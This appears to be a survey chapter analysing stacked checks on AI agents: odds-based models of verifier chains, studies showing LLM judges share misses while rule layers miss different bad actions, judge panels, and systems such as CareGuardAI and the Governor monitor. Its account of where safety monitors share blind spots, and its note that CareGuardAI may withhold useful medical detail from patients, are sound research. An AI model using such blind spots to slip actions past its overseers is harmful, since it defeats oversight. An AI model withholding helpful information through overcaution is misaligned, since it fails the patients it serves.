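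The same reasoning applies to evaluators. If some bad refunds are obvious and others are subtle, two evaluators that never share information will still tend to miss the same subtle ones.

Checks that work by different methods can do better. The variance is then replaced by a covariance, which can be negative if what is hard for one method is easy for the other. In that case, the joint failure rate falls below the product of the individual failure rates. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this in a real system. But under their model, two different methods with the same individual failure rates should still fail together less often on average than two versions made by one method, even if the correlation between them is positive. This advantage can disappear if the second method is much less reliable.

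### The Odds Law

Longer chains of checks are easier to analyze using odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. For example, 90% accuracy means odds of 9. Suppose a check accepts a share β of right answers and a share α of wrong ones (its miss rate). By Bayes' rule, the odds among accepted answers are the original odds times β/α. The refund evaluator accepts 95% of right decisions and 20% of wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds by 4.75, from 9 to 42.75, which is equivalent to the 97.7% accuracy in the table.

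Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, extends this to a chain in which the harness releases an answer only if every check accepts it. If the checks' errors are independent among right answers and among wrong answers, then after k identical checks

log-odds after = log-odds before + k × log(β/α)

Each check adds the same amount to the log-odds that an accepted answer is right, so the failure rate falls exponentially. In Aksu's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, and each check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Accuracy among accepted answers rises to 83.0% after one check, 95.1% after two, 98.7% after three and 99.92% after five.

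These figures don't count the right answers that the checks reject. Only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of right answers pass all five checks, so without retries the system releases a right answer in 18% of cases. Aksu's design compensates by generating new answers until one passes.

The formula also holds only if each check brings new evidence. Aksu proves that when all the checks in a chain use the same evidence, the chain can't be more reliable than the best single decision based on that evidence. For example, five evaluators given the same incomplete order record can't recover a fact missing from it. Aksu leaves open how much a chain gains when its checks are only partly correlated.

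### Why later checks catch less

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, answers that question by letting the chance of fooling a check vary from error to error. Each wrong answer has its own value of α, and given that value, the checks decide independently. If right answers always pass, then

log-odds after k checks = log-odds before − ln(average of αᵏ)

This is the Odds Law when α is the same for every error. If α varies between errors, each check adds less than the one before it.

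Each further check catches a smaller share of the errors that reach it, even if it is as good as the first, because earlier checks have removed most of the easy ones. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and each check misses 10% of the obvious errors and 50% of the subtle ones. The first check misses 30% of all errors, leaving 5 obvious and 25 subtle. The second misses 43% of those, and the third misses 48% of what remains, because almost every error that reaches it is subtle.

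Han's main example starts with an agent that is right half the time. Each check catches 70% of errors on average, and two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The values of α follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The last column, calculated from the same distribution, gives the share of the remaining errors that the final check in the chain catches.

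| Number of checks | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy with correlation 0.3 | Remaining errors caught by the last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 70% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 49% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 38% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 26% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 14% |

The formula that assumes independent checks understates the failure rate by a factor of about 20 with five checks and about 3,000 with ten. Both formulas give the same result for the first check, so you can't tell which one applies by measuring a single check.

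In a long chain of checks correlated this way, the failure rate falls as a power of the number of checks. Here, doubling the number of checks eventually cuts failures by a factor of about 3.1, while adding just one independent check would cut them by a factor of 3.3. To reach 99.9%, the lower of the two thresholds for high-stakes work mentioned earlier, the shop would need six independent checks or about 65 correlated ones.

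Adding a different kind of check would help more than adding more of the same kind. Five correlated checks bring accuracy to 95.3%. A sixth that also catches 70% of errors, but whose misses are independent of theirs, would raise it to 98.5%, while five more correlated checks would raise it only to 98.2%. Han suggests using a different model family, another source of evidence or a tool. None of these guarantees independent errors, and a different model that reads the same incomplete record may miss the same facts.

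### Errors that no check of that kind catches

In the example above, accuracy still approaches 100% as the chain gets longer, because every error has some chance of being caught. Some real errors may be impossible for the evaluators to catch. For example, if they can't see that an item was a final sale, they may approve the refund however many times they review it.

Let p be the share of answers that are right before checking, and w the share of errors that always pass. Even if the chain removes every other error and keeps every right answer, a share p of right answers and (1 − p)w of wrong ones remains. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

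p / (p + (1 − p)w)

If half the answers are right and 10% of the errors always pass, at most 90.9% of the accepted answers can be right, however many checks are added. For the refund agent, which starts at 90%, the same share of undetectable errors gives a ceiling of 98.9%. It could reach 99.9% only if less than about 0.9% of its errors always passed.

The whole chain can multiply the odds by at most 1/w. A check that looks up the item's sale terms could raise this limit, because it might catch errors that previously always passed.

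Chen derives a similar limit for systems that choose among several models' answers, by voting or by routing each question to one model. Such a system can't be right when every model is wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions that at least one model gets right.

### When another check makes accuracy worse

Real checks also sometimes reject correct answers. Eckhardt and Lee had already asked whether adding software versions always lowers the failure rate or whether there is a best number of versions. In Han's model, there can be a best number of checks even if they cost nothing.

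Another check raises accuracy only if the remaining right answers are more likely to pass it than the remaining errors are. The first check usually meets this condition easily. But as more checks are added, the remaining errors are increasingly those that almost always pass. If few right answers pass as easily, new checks eventually remove a larger share of the right answers than of the errors.

Han gives an example in which half the answers are right before any checks. Each check accepts an average of 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and both rates vary from answer to answer.

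| Number of checks | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy when both rates vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 62.3% |

Accuracy peaks at five checks. The fifth check accepts 75% of the remaining right answers and 74% of the remaining errors, so it raises accuracy very slightly. The sixth accepts 76% of the right answers and 78% of the errors, so accuracy starts to fall. The yield is already very low after five checks, because only 18% of the right answers pass all of them. Of the 50 right answers in every 100 initial answers, the system would release nine.

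These checks have a high false-alarm rate of 33%, compared with 5% for the refund evaluator. If the evaluator's misses followed the same kind of curve, with a correlation of 0.3, accuracy would start to fall only after about 35 checks. It could peak much sooner if the evaluator has a blind spot. Suppose the evaluator misses 20% of errors, half of those missed errors would pass every check, and its false alarms are independent. Accuracy is then 98.65% after two checks, 98.71% after three and 98.65% again after four. That loss is negligible, but each extra check also withholds about 40 right decisions in every 1,000 requests.

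If every attempt has the same mix of right and wrong answers, the answers that pass are equally accurate whether or not the harness retries until one passes. Retries can recover the yield lost when checks reject right answers, but they don't move the peak. So the model doesn't support Han's suggestion that, with retries, rejecting right answers adds time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

Some harnesses accept an answer when most of the checks approve it, rather than all. This makes one false alarm less likely to block good work, but repeated votes can also make a shared mistake more likely to pass. If each call to a judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of independent calls will approve it 65% of the time with three votes and 68% with five. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses a system that generates many candidates and submits one that the judges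 accept. Extra votes lower the best accuracy this system can reach exactly when they raise the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. In Iyengar's data, judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, but not on the science questions in GPQA.

### The best number of checks

If checks cost money, it can pay to stop well before accuracy peaks. Han models the choice by maximising

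value of a right answer × accuracy − cost of a check × number of checks

The best number of checks grows with the logarithm of the value-to-cost ratio if the checks are independent, and as a power of that ratio if they are correlated in the way described above. The table applies this rule to Han's main example, where half the answers start out right, each check catches 70% of errors on average, and right answers always pass.

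| Value of a right answer ÷ cost of a check | Best number if independent | Accuracy | Best number with correlation 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 91.7% | 1 | 76.9% |
| 100 | 4 | 99.2% | 6 | 96.3% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 99.93% | 15 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 99.99% | about 37 | 99.8% |

Correlation between checks reduces the number worth running when a right answer is worth little compared with the cost of a check, because the second check no longer pays for itself. When a right answer is worth a lot, correlation increases that number, because many errors remain and catching even a few of them justifies another check. In that case, the builder spends more than with independent checks and still gets lower accuracy.

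These numbers apply when the only option is to add another check of the same kind and right answers never fail a check. They also leave out the delay from running 37 checks. If the checks had a blind spot or often rejected right answers, the best number of checks would be smaller.

### What the model assumes

Han's model assumes that a given error is equally likely to pass each check in the chain. This reasonably describes repeated calls to one evaluator, or several evaluators with the same weaknesses. It is only a rough approximation for a chain that mixes a rule, a test suite and a model judge, because an error the judge misses may be easy for the rule to catch. A model of a mixed chain would need a separate probability for each kind of check.

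The exact figures also depend on how α varies. Two sets of errors can have the same average miss rate and the same correlation but different numbers of errors that almost always pass, and those errors determine how much a long chain of checks can catch.

In principle, a builder can estimate the correlation by running the same check at least twice on each of a set of known errors. The errors have to be ones the agent made, because a check may catch invented mistakes easily and still miss the kind the agent makes. In Han's simulations of 4,000 cases, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.27 when the true correlation was 0.30.

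The ceiling is much harder to estimate. Han compared two simulated sets, one in which 10% of errors always passed and one in which the same 10% passed 97% of the time. The ceiling was 91% in the first and 100% in the second. The results looked nearly identical with five verdicts per error, but the difference became clear with 50.

Han has validated the method only on synthetic data. In one test, the model used up to eight verdicts per error to predict 95.4% accuracy after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. But the simulated errors followed the same kind of distribution that the model assumes, so the match is evidence that the estimation works, but not that real checks behave this way.

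## Do real checks fail on the same cases?

Software engineers began testing the assumption that failures are independent in the 1980s, using programs written by people. Researchers have since tested it on programs written by models and on the checks that guard agents. They found shared failures nearly everywhere, but far fewer when a fixed rule was paired with a model judge than when two model judges were paired.

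### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, who did not communicate, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Individually they were very reliable, but more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply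 to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of programmers. Of their 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The specification called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. Different agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

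Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs by removing errors that only one program made. However, more than half of all the individual failures came from a single very poor program, which two better programs could always outvote. Voting left shared errors in place, and the groups of three that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, roughly as many as a typical faulty program alone.

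Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered far more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, discarded those that failed basic tests, and simulated votes among the rest. The share of fully correct results rose from 88% for one program to 90% with three and 91% with five. The gain from five-way voting was only 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

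Drawing all five programs from one model reduced that figure to 24%. Varying the programming language helped a little, and varying the prompt made almost no difference. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, which was right 98% of the time alone. The strongest pair of models reached 97%.

Programs that fail different tests may still share a fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most contained the same reasoning error. However, the 44% figure may understate how different the programs were, because the value expected under independence was calculated as if every test were equally hard.

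### Rules and judges on the same actions

Unlike a vote, a stack of guardrails fails only when every check misses the same bad action. Yang measured how often that happens on 1,119 labelled agent actions. Of these, 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed, and 180 should get only a warning. Yang left the warning cases out of the error rates.

The rule layer consisted of 174 text patterns. The four judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, although the service used the older Opus 4.8 for 50 of the Opus judge's 112 batches. The judges read each proposed action without its human-written description, which often named the threat.

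| Pair | Missed alone | Expected to miss together | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The Opus judge missed 59 bad actions. Haiku caught 30 of them and the rule layer caught 52, even though the rule layer missed more bad actions overall than Haiku did.

To compare stacks whose checks have different miss rates, Yang converts each result into "multiplication-equivalent layers":

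n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the checks' individual miss rates. The result is the number of independent checks, each with miss rate g, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. For Haiku and Opus it is ln(29/560) / ln(59/560), or 1.32, so the two judges are equivalent to about one and a third independent checks. The rule layer and Opus score 2.06, which is above 2 because they failed together slightly less often than independence predicts.

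Two checks that miss exactly the same cases score 1. If one misses more than the other, the lowest possible score is higher than 1, because the rate at which both miss can't exceed the better check's own miss rate. The table also gives this minimum. The judges could also reply "review", which sends the action to a person, and these figures count that reply as a miss.

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Minimum possible |
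|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rule layer and one judge (four pairs) | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Four judges together scored lower on this measure than any one of them paired with the rule layer. Using a judge from another company didn't help much. A DeepSeek judge, tested on two of the three sets of actions, scored between 1.26 and 1.34 when paired with each of the other judges.

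The correlation between the rule layer's misses and a judge's was close to zero (a median of 0.01, compared with 0.43 for two judges). This doesn't prove that their misses are independent, because each rule-and-judge pair missed only 7 to 14 bad actions together and Yang's formal test for independence was inconclusive. The difference between rule-and-judge pairs and pairs of judges is better supported, since it reappeared when Yang collected the judges' verdicts again with fixed model versions.

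A sample of this size also can't support claims about very rare failures. Even if a stack had caught all 560 bad actions, its true miss rate could be about 0.5%. Butler and Finelli argue more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

### When a better check adds nothing

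Builders often choose a check by its accuracy when tested alone. Yang tested whether this accuracy predicts how much the check adds to a stack. For each of the four ways to choose three of the four judges, Yang counted the bad actions that all three missed and an added check caught. The table gives the sum of these counts, so the same action can be counted more than once.

| Added check | Miss rate alone | New catches if "review" is a miss | New catches if "review" is a catch |
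|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud systems | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| Fourth judge (average miss rate) | 13.3% | 22 | 21 |
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but did not reduce the stack's misses, because the judges were already catching nearly everything those rules caught. The crude list of forbidden patterns missed six bad actions in seven, yet it caught a few that three judges had let through. Yang warns against generalising from one set of cloud rules, but this case is enough to show that improving one layer's score doesn't guarantee a better stack. The refund shop should test a candidate for its second evaluator on the bad refunds that the first one missed.

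### When escalation counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 bad actions, while the other judges did so for 2 to 17. If those replies count as catches, its miss rate is 1.4%, by far the lowest of the judges, but if they count as misses, the rate rises to 9.8%, which is ordinary for the group.

Yang lists five conclusions that reversed with this choice, each time in favour of GPT-5.5 when "review" counted as a catch:

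- GPT-5.5 looked far more accurate than the other judges.
- Its misses seemed only weakly correlated with theirs.
- Stacks that included the rule layer beat pairs of judges in 6 of 12 comparisons, instead of all 12.
- A fourth judge seemed to add 21 catches to the three Claude judges, but 8 of these were only escalations.
- Pairing judges from different companies seemed about twice as beneficial.

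"Reversed" is too strong for some of these, where the effect changed in size but not in direction, but the problem is real. If the harness pays escalated refunds without review, an evaluator that escalates every doubtful case looks excellent in testing but prevents no losses. If the harness instead holds them for a supervisor who examines them carefully, it is fair to count them as catches.

### Unfamiliar actions

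The rule layer had an advantage on most of these actions. Its developers had tuned it on 300 of them, and another 630 came from the same project, which had added rules when those cases exposed gaps. The rule layer missed about 6% of the bad actions in each set.

The remaining 189 actions involved areas such as cloud permissions and software deployment, which the rules were not written to cover. The rule layer missed 46 of the 87 bad actions among them, or 52.9%. Even if its errors are independent of a judge's, a check with this miss rate lets through about half of what the judge misses. When "review" counted as a miss, stacks with the rule layer beat pairs of judges in all 12 comparisons on the 630 project cases, but in only one on these 189.

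Yang also ran the rule layer and three Claude judges on 558 risky commands collected by a different team. The rule layer missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. Pairs that included the rule layer scored only about halfway from complete overlap to independence, and pairs of judges scored between 11% and 19% of the way. A builder therefore can't assume that the near-independence of rules and judges in the main results will carry over to new kinds of action.

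None of these figures covers an adversary who adapts to the checks.

### False alarms

On the 379 harmless actions, Haiku raised 18 false alarms, Opus raised 16, and Sonnet 5 raised only 4. If either one can block an action, Haiku and Opus together would reject between 18 and 34 harmless actions (4.7% to 9.0%), depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

False alarm rates also changed sharply between versions and test conditions. The table shows three sets of verdicts from Sonnet judges.

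| Judge | Bad actions missed (of 560) | False alarms (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 95 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.6, new run | 21 | 76 |
| Sonnet 4.6, older run | 38 | 6 |

Sonnet 5 was much more lenient than Sonnet 4.6 in the new run. But the two runs recorded as Sonnet 4.6 also differ, with false alarm rates of 20% and 1.6%. They used different instructions and batch sizes, and the older run has no log of which version replied. Whichever run Yang used, two judges still missed far more of the same cases than a judge and the rule layer did. A builder who changes the prompt or model should measure false alarms again, even if an earlier test showed which kinds of check work well together.

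### Panels of judges

Yang's judges came from three companies and still shared many misses. Larger studies of other tasks show that this is common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the second leaderboard, agreement was about seven points higher for models from the same company and eight points higher for those with the same architecture. It was also higher when both models were more accurate.

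Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models should be expected to agree on them more often than if they chose at random. Whatever its cause, the agreement matters for evaluators, because one that would have made the agent's mistake itself is likely to approve it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. This can happen even if the judge has no preference for its own outputs.

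Nogueira and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since stronger models' programs shared fewer failures with other models' programs. However, the two studies measure different things. A strong model may avoid the simple bugs that weaker models share, yet agree with another strong model when both get a difficult question wrong. Neither result is enough to assume that checks by better models will be more independent.

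Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes:

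k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

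All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent votes on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, where the right answers are clearer.

*SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to check labels for online products. Its panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only about 2.6 effective votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. Effective votes describe errors in a vote, so they can't be compared with Yang's equivalent layers, which describe misses in a stack where any check can block.

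### Shared training or hard cases?

Checks might miss the same errors because they learned from similar data, or because some errors are hard for any check to catch. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that hard cases alone are enough to make independently built programs fail together. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that shared training makes this worse. A model that tends to produce a certain flaw has learned it as a normal pattern, so a model with similar training is unlikely to flag it.

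Some evidence suggests that checks are more likely to fail together when they share an origin. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The five-way votes also gained more when the programs came from different models. In Kohli's panel, however, the difference was small (about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them), and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. This could be because competing companies' models share training data, or because the same items are hard for all of them.

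Other results fit the hard-case explanation. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 14 competent decision systems made errors concentrated on the same 141 situations. Zhang takes this to mean that the errors come from the situations rather than random noise. But if the systems had similar training, that might be why their errors overlapped.

The same ambiguity affects attempts to measure how much difficulty explains. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall from the accuracy expected of independent judges. With finer groups this rose to 13.5%. Yang measured difficulty by how many of the other checks missed an action, and it explained much more of the judges' excess joint misses:

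| Checks used to measure difficulty | Share explained if "review" is a catch | Share explained if "review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rule layer | 31.8% | 48.1% |

The percentages from the two studies describe different quantities, but part of the gap probably comes from how the studies measure difficulty. An item that most models get wrong may be easy for people. If a study uses other language models to measure difficulty, an error that comes from their shared training makes the case look hard. Yang concludes that the data can't separate the effect of shared training from that of difficulty.

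Yang also found that disguised commands, such as encoded ones, were not a shared weakness of the judges. Two judges missed them together less often than other bad actions, although very few joint misses involved a disguise.

Ghanem proposes comparing how often a check misses the agent's own errors with how often it misses errors planted from an independent source. A higher miss rate on the agent's own errors would suggest that the agent and the check share weaknesses. It could also mean that the agent's errors are subtler, so the comparison requires two sets of errors that are equally hard to detect. The refund shop's first remedy should depend on what causes a shared weakness. A different model may help if the evaluators share a bias from training, but not if they lack the same fact.

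## What happened when the three layers were combined in one system?

Reflection, guardrails and evaluators do different jobs, so they might complement each other better than two judges do. A guardrail's refusal could give reflection a specific fault to correct, and an evaluator could detect when reflection has made a good draft worse. But if a combined system outperforms the bare model, the whole gain may come from one layer, so an experiment has to compare the combination with each layer alone to show a joint benefit.

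### How to measure a joint benefit

Let R(0) be the agent's reliability with no added layers, measured for example by its yield. R(A) and R(B) are its reliability with one layer, and R(AB) is its reliability with both. The interaction is

R(AB) − R(A) − R(B) + R(0)

This is positive when the two layers together produce a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, and negative when they produce a smaller one.

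Shinn and colleagues tested all four combinations of reflection and tests on 50 Rust programming problems. The success rate was 60% with neither, 52% with reflection alone, 60% with tests alone and 68% with both. The interaction is 68 − 52 − 60 + 60, or +16 points, which means the combination did 16 points better than the separate effects would predict. Builders hope for this kind of result, but the difference is only eight problems. If the four results came from separate samples, the 95% margin of error on the interaction would be about 27 points either way.

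The interaction can be negative even when the layers don't duplicate each other. Suppose an agent fails on 40% of tasks, and each of two layers independently fixes half of the failures. Either layer alone raises success from 60% to 80%. Together they leave a quarter of the failures, so success is 90% and the interaction is −10 points. It is therefore also worth comparing the share of failures that remains with both layers to the product of the shares that each leaves alone (here 0.5 × 0.5).

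Measuring the separate and combined effects of reflection, a guardrail and an evaluator takes a full factorial experiment, which tests all eight combinations of the layers switched on or off. All eight are needed to estimate the baseline, the three separate gains, the three pairwise interactions and the interaction among all three. None of the studies below ran such an experiment, so their results can't show how the three layers work together.

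Most researchers instead start with the full system and remove one layer at a time. For two layers, the loss from removing A is

R(AB) − R(B) = [R(A) − R(0)] + interaction

The loss therefore includes both the layer's effect on its own and its interaction with the other layer. The table gives invented success rates for two versions of the refund agent, each with a guardrail and a critic.

| | No layers | Either layer alone | Both | Interaction | Loss from removing one |
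|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers fix the same errors | 80% | 88% | 89% | −7 | 1 |
| Layers work only together | 80% | 80% | 89% | +9 | 9 |

The full system gains nine points in both cases. In the first, removing either layer alone barely lowers the score, so both look nearly useless. In the second, removing either layer eliminates the gain, so each appears to account for all nine points. With three layers, removing one measures only what it adds to the other two.

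Interactions between layers also take more data to measure than the gain from one layer. With success rates near 90%, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain from one layer takes about 1,100 runs split between two conditions. The same chance of detecting a five-point interaction takes about 4,500 runs split between four. Running the same tasks in every condition lowers both numbers, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out.

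### All three layers on patients' questions

Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, describe a system for answering patients' medical questions that comes closest to the full combination. It handles each question in five steps:

1. A controller, the small model Phi-3.5, sorts the question into one of six risk categories and looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy. If important details are missing, it asks the patient multiple-choice questions. Fixed rules then turn the results into instructions, such as not to prescribe.
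2. GPT-4o-mini writes an answer under those instructions.
3. Two evaluators, both running Llama-3.1-8B, score the answer from 1 to 5. One scores clinical risk, and the other scores the risk of hallucination, meaning false, unsupported or illogical claims.
4. If both scores are 2 or lower, the system releases the answer. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini revises it using the evaluators' findings, up to three times.
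5. If an answer still scores too high, the system blocks it and refers the patient to a health professional.

The release rule is a guardrail, and the revision loop is a form of reflection that uses criticism from other models. The controller is a fourth layer, which acts before GPT-4o-mini writes anything.

The controller accounted for most of the measured drop in unsafe answers. On PatientSafeBench, a set of 466 adversarial patient questions, 19.7% of GPT-4o-mini's answers (about 92) broke a safety rule. Adding the controller, without evaluators or revision, cut the rate to 2.8% (about 13). For questions that asked for a prescription, the rate fell from 57.7% to 11.3%.

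Nasarian and colleagues don't say who or what judged these violations, and the standard seems strict. In their main example of an unsafe answer, GPT-4o-mini tells a pregnant woman to consult her doctor before taking aspirin, and adds that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of pre-eclampsia. The controlled version also refers her to her doctor but leaves out the point about low doses. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answers that tell the patient less. The researchers acknowledge that the system can be too cautious with low-risk questions, but they didn't measure how useful its answers were, so we don't know how many were both safe and helpful.

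The later layers had little to do. The table converts the reported percentages into approximate numbers of answers.

| Test set | Questions | Answers revised | Answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientSafeBench | 466 | 1 | 6 |
| MedSafetyBench | 450 | 5 | 1 |
| MedHallu | 200 | 1 | 1 |

In ordinary runs, the evaluators rarely sent answers to the loop, which revised about seven of 1,116. (The PatientSafeBench row doesn't fit the described design, in which the system revises an answer before blocking it.) The loop can repair a bad answer when it gets one. When the researchers planted an answer with exact drug doses for a child's fever, the loop replaced it with general advice to consult a professional.

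The evaluators may have sent too few answers to the controller. About 13 violations remained in the controller test on PatientSafeBench, but in the full system the evaluators objected to only six answers to the same questions. GPT-4o-mini may have written different answers the second time, and the two tests may have used different standards. Still, the gap suggests the evaluators released several answers the first test would have counted as violations. The average clinical risk score on these questions was 2.02 and the release limit was 2, so the evaluator must have given nearly every answer exactly 2, which did little to separate safer answers from riskier ones.

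A more basic problem with the overall result is that the system graded its own answers and no clinicians checked them. Nasarian and colleagues report that 98.7% to 99.8% of its answers were "deployable", compared with 60% to 86.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone. An answer counts as deployable if the system's own evaluators give it low risk scores, so any error they miss counts as a success. In a separate test, the hallucination evaluator had an AUROC of 77%, meaning it would give a randomly chosen false answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one about 77% of the time. An evaluator this weak can't support the reported finding that no answer was both clinically safe and hallucinated.

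Nasarian and colleagues also tested the system on MedHallu with one part removed at a time, but the versions differ in more than the missing part. Without the controller, the system revised none of the 61% of answers that exceeded the limits, so the revision loop was apparently off as well. Without the clinical evaluator, the system revised 60.5% of answers, compared with 0.5% in the full version. Removing an evaluator takes away a reason to revise, so the revision rate should have fallen or stayed the same.

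Nasarian and colleagues conclude from these results that the controller alone helps only a little and that evaluation and the release rule bring larger gains. The PatientSafeBench comparison, which changed only the controller, suggests the opposite. It also fits the theory of layered checks, in which a strong first layer leaves few errors for later ones. But it doesn't show that the evaluators and the loop would add little without the controller, because no valid test covers that case.

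The full system took an average of 13.8 seconds per question. No response time is given for GPT-4o-mini alone, so the added delay is unknown. Newer models could make the extra layers more or less worthwhile, since a better writing model would leave fewer errors to catch and better evaluators would catch more of them.

### A run-time monitor added to Reflexion

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) describes DunCrew, a general-purpose assistant that combines reflection with a monitor called Governor. DunCrew, which ran on Qwen-3.6-plus-preview, already used a form of Reflexion. When a tool failed, the agent reflected on the failure and tried again.

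Governor checks for problems over longer stretches of work. Fixed code labels each tool call as exploring, executing or verifying, and the model labels its own planning steps. A set of rules then checks the sequence. One rule fires after 12 exploring steps in a row, and another after three executing steps without a check. When a rule fires, Governor adds a short warning, typically 50 to 100 tokens, to the agent's next prompt. The agent can ignore the warning, so Governor is closer to the reminders tested on coding agents than to a guardrail.

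Deng compares three groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Success | Average tokens | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool errors | 97.0% | 119,000 | 12.4 |
| Tool errors, Reflexion only | 89.6% | 270,000 | 18.7 |
| Governor and Reflexion | 94.3% | 154,000 | 14.1 |

In the last two rows, success is 4.7 points higher and token use 43% lower with Governor added to Reflexion, but the rows probably cover different kinds of task. The Reflexion row covers tasks in which a tool failed. The success rate and token count in the last row match those for all 246 tasks after Governor's introduction, which would include tasks where nothing went wrong. If 47% of those tasks needed Reflexion, as in the full data, and the rest succeeded 97.0% of the time, the success rate on tasks that needed Reflexion would be about 91%, less than two points above Reflexion alone.

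The other comparison includes every task before and after Governor's introduction on 31 March 2026. Success rose from 88.1% of 101 tasks to 94.3% of 246, while average token use fell from 275,000 to 154,000. Deng kept the system prompt fixed throughout, so prompt changes can't explain the difference. However, tasks weren't randomly assigned. People used the assistant for whatever they needed that day, and the later tasks may have been easier, which would have raised success and reduced token use even without Governor. The average number of steps per task also fell, from 22.2 to 14.0, which could be due to Governor or to easier tasks. With only 12 failures before the change and 14 after it, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −1 to +13 points even if the tasks were equally hard.

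Deng also reports that tasks succeeded more often when a rule fired (96.4%) than when none did (86.8%). This is weak evidence too, because a rule that waits for 12 exploring steps can't fire in a task that fails on the third step. In the same records, a rule for stopping long tasks has one of the best success rates (100% of 43 tasks), but Deng disabled it after finding that long tasks usually succeed.

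Deng then applied the same labels to 2,000 records of SWE-agent, a coding agent. The longest stretch of exploring averaged 11.0 steps in failed runs and 4.8 in successful ones, so long searches were associated with failure in a second system too. But an agent may search for longer because its task is harder, and interrupting the search wouldn't make the task easier.

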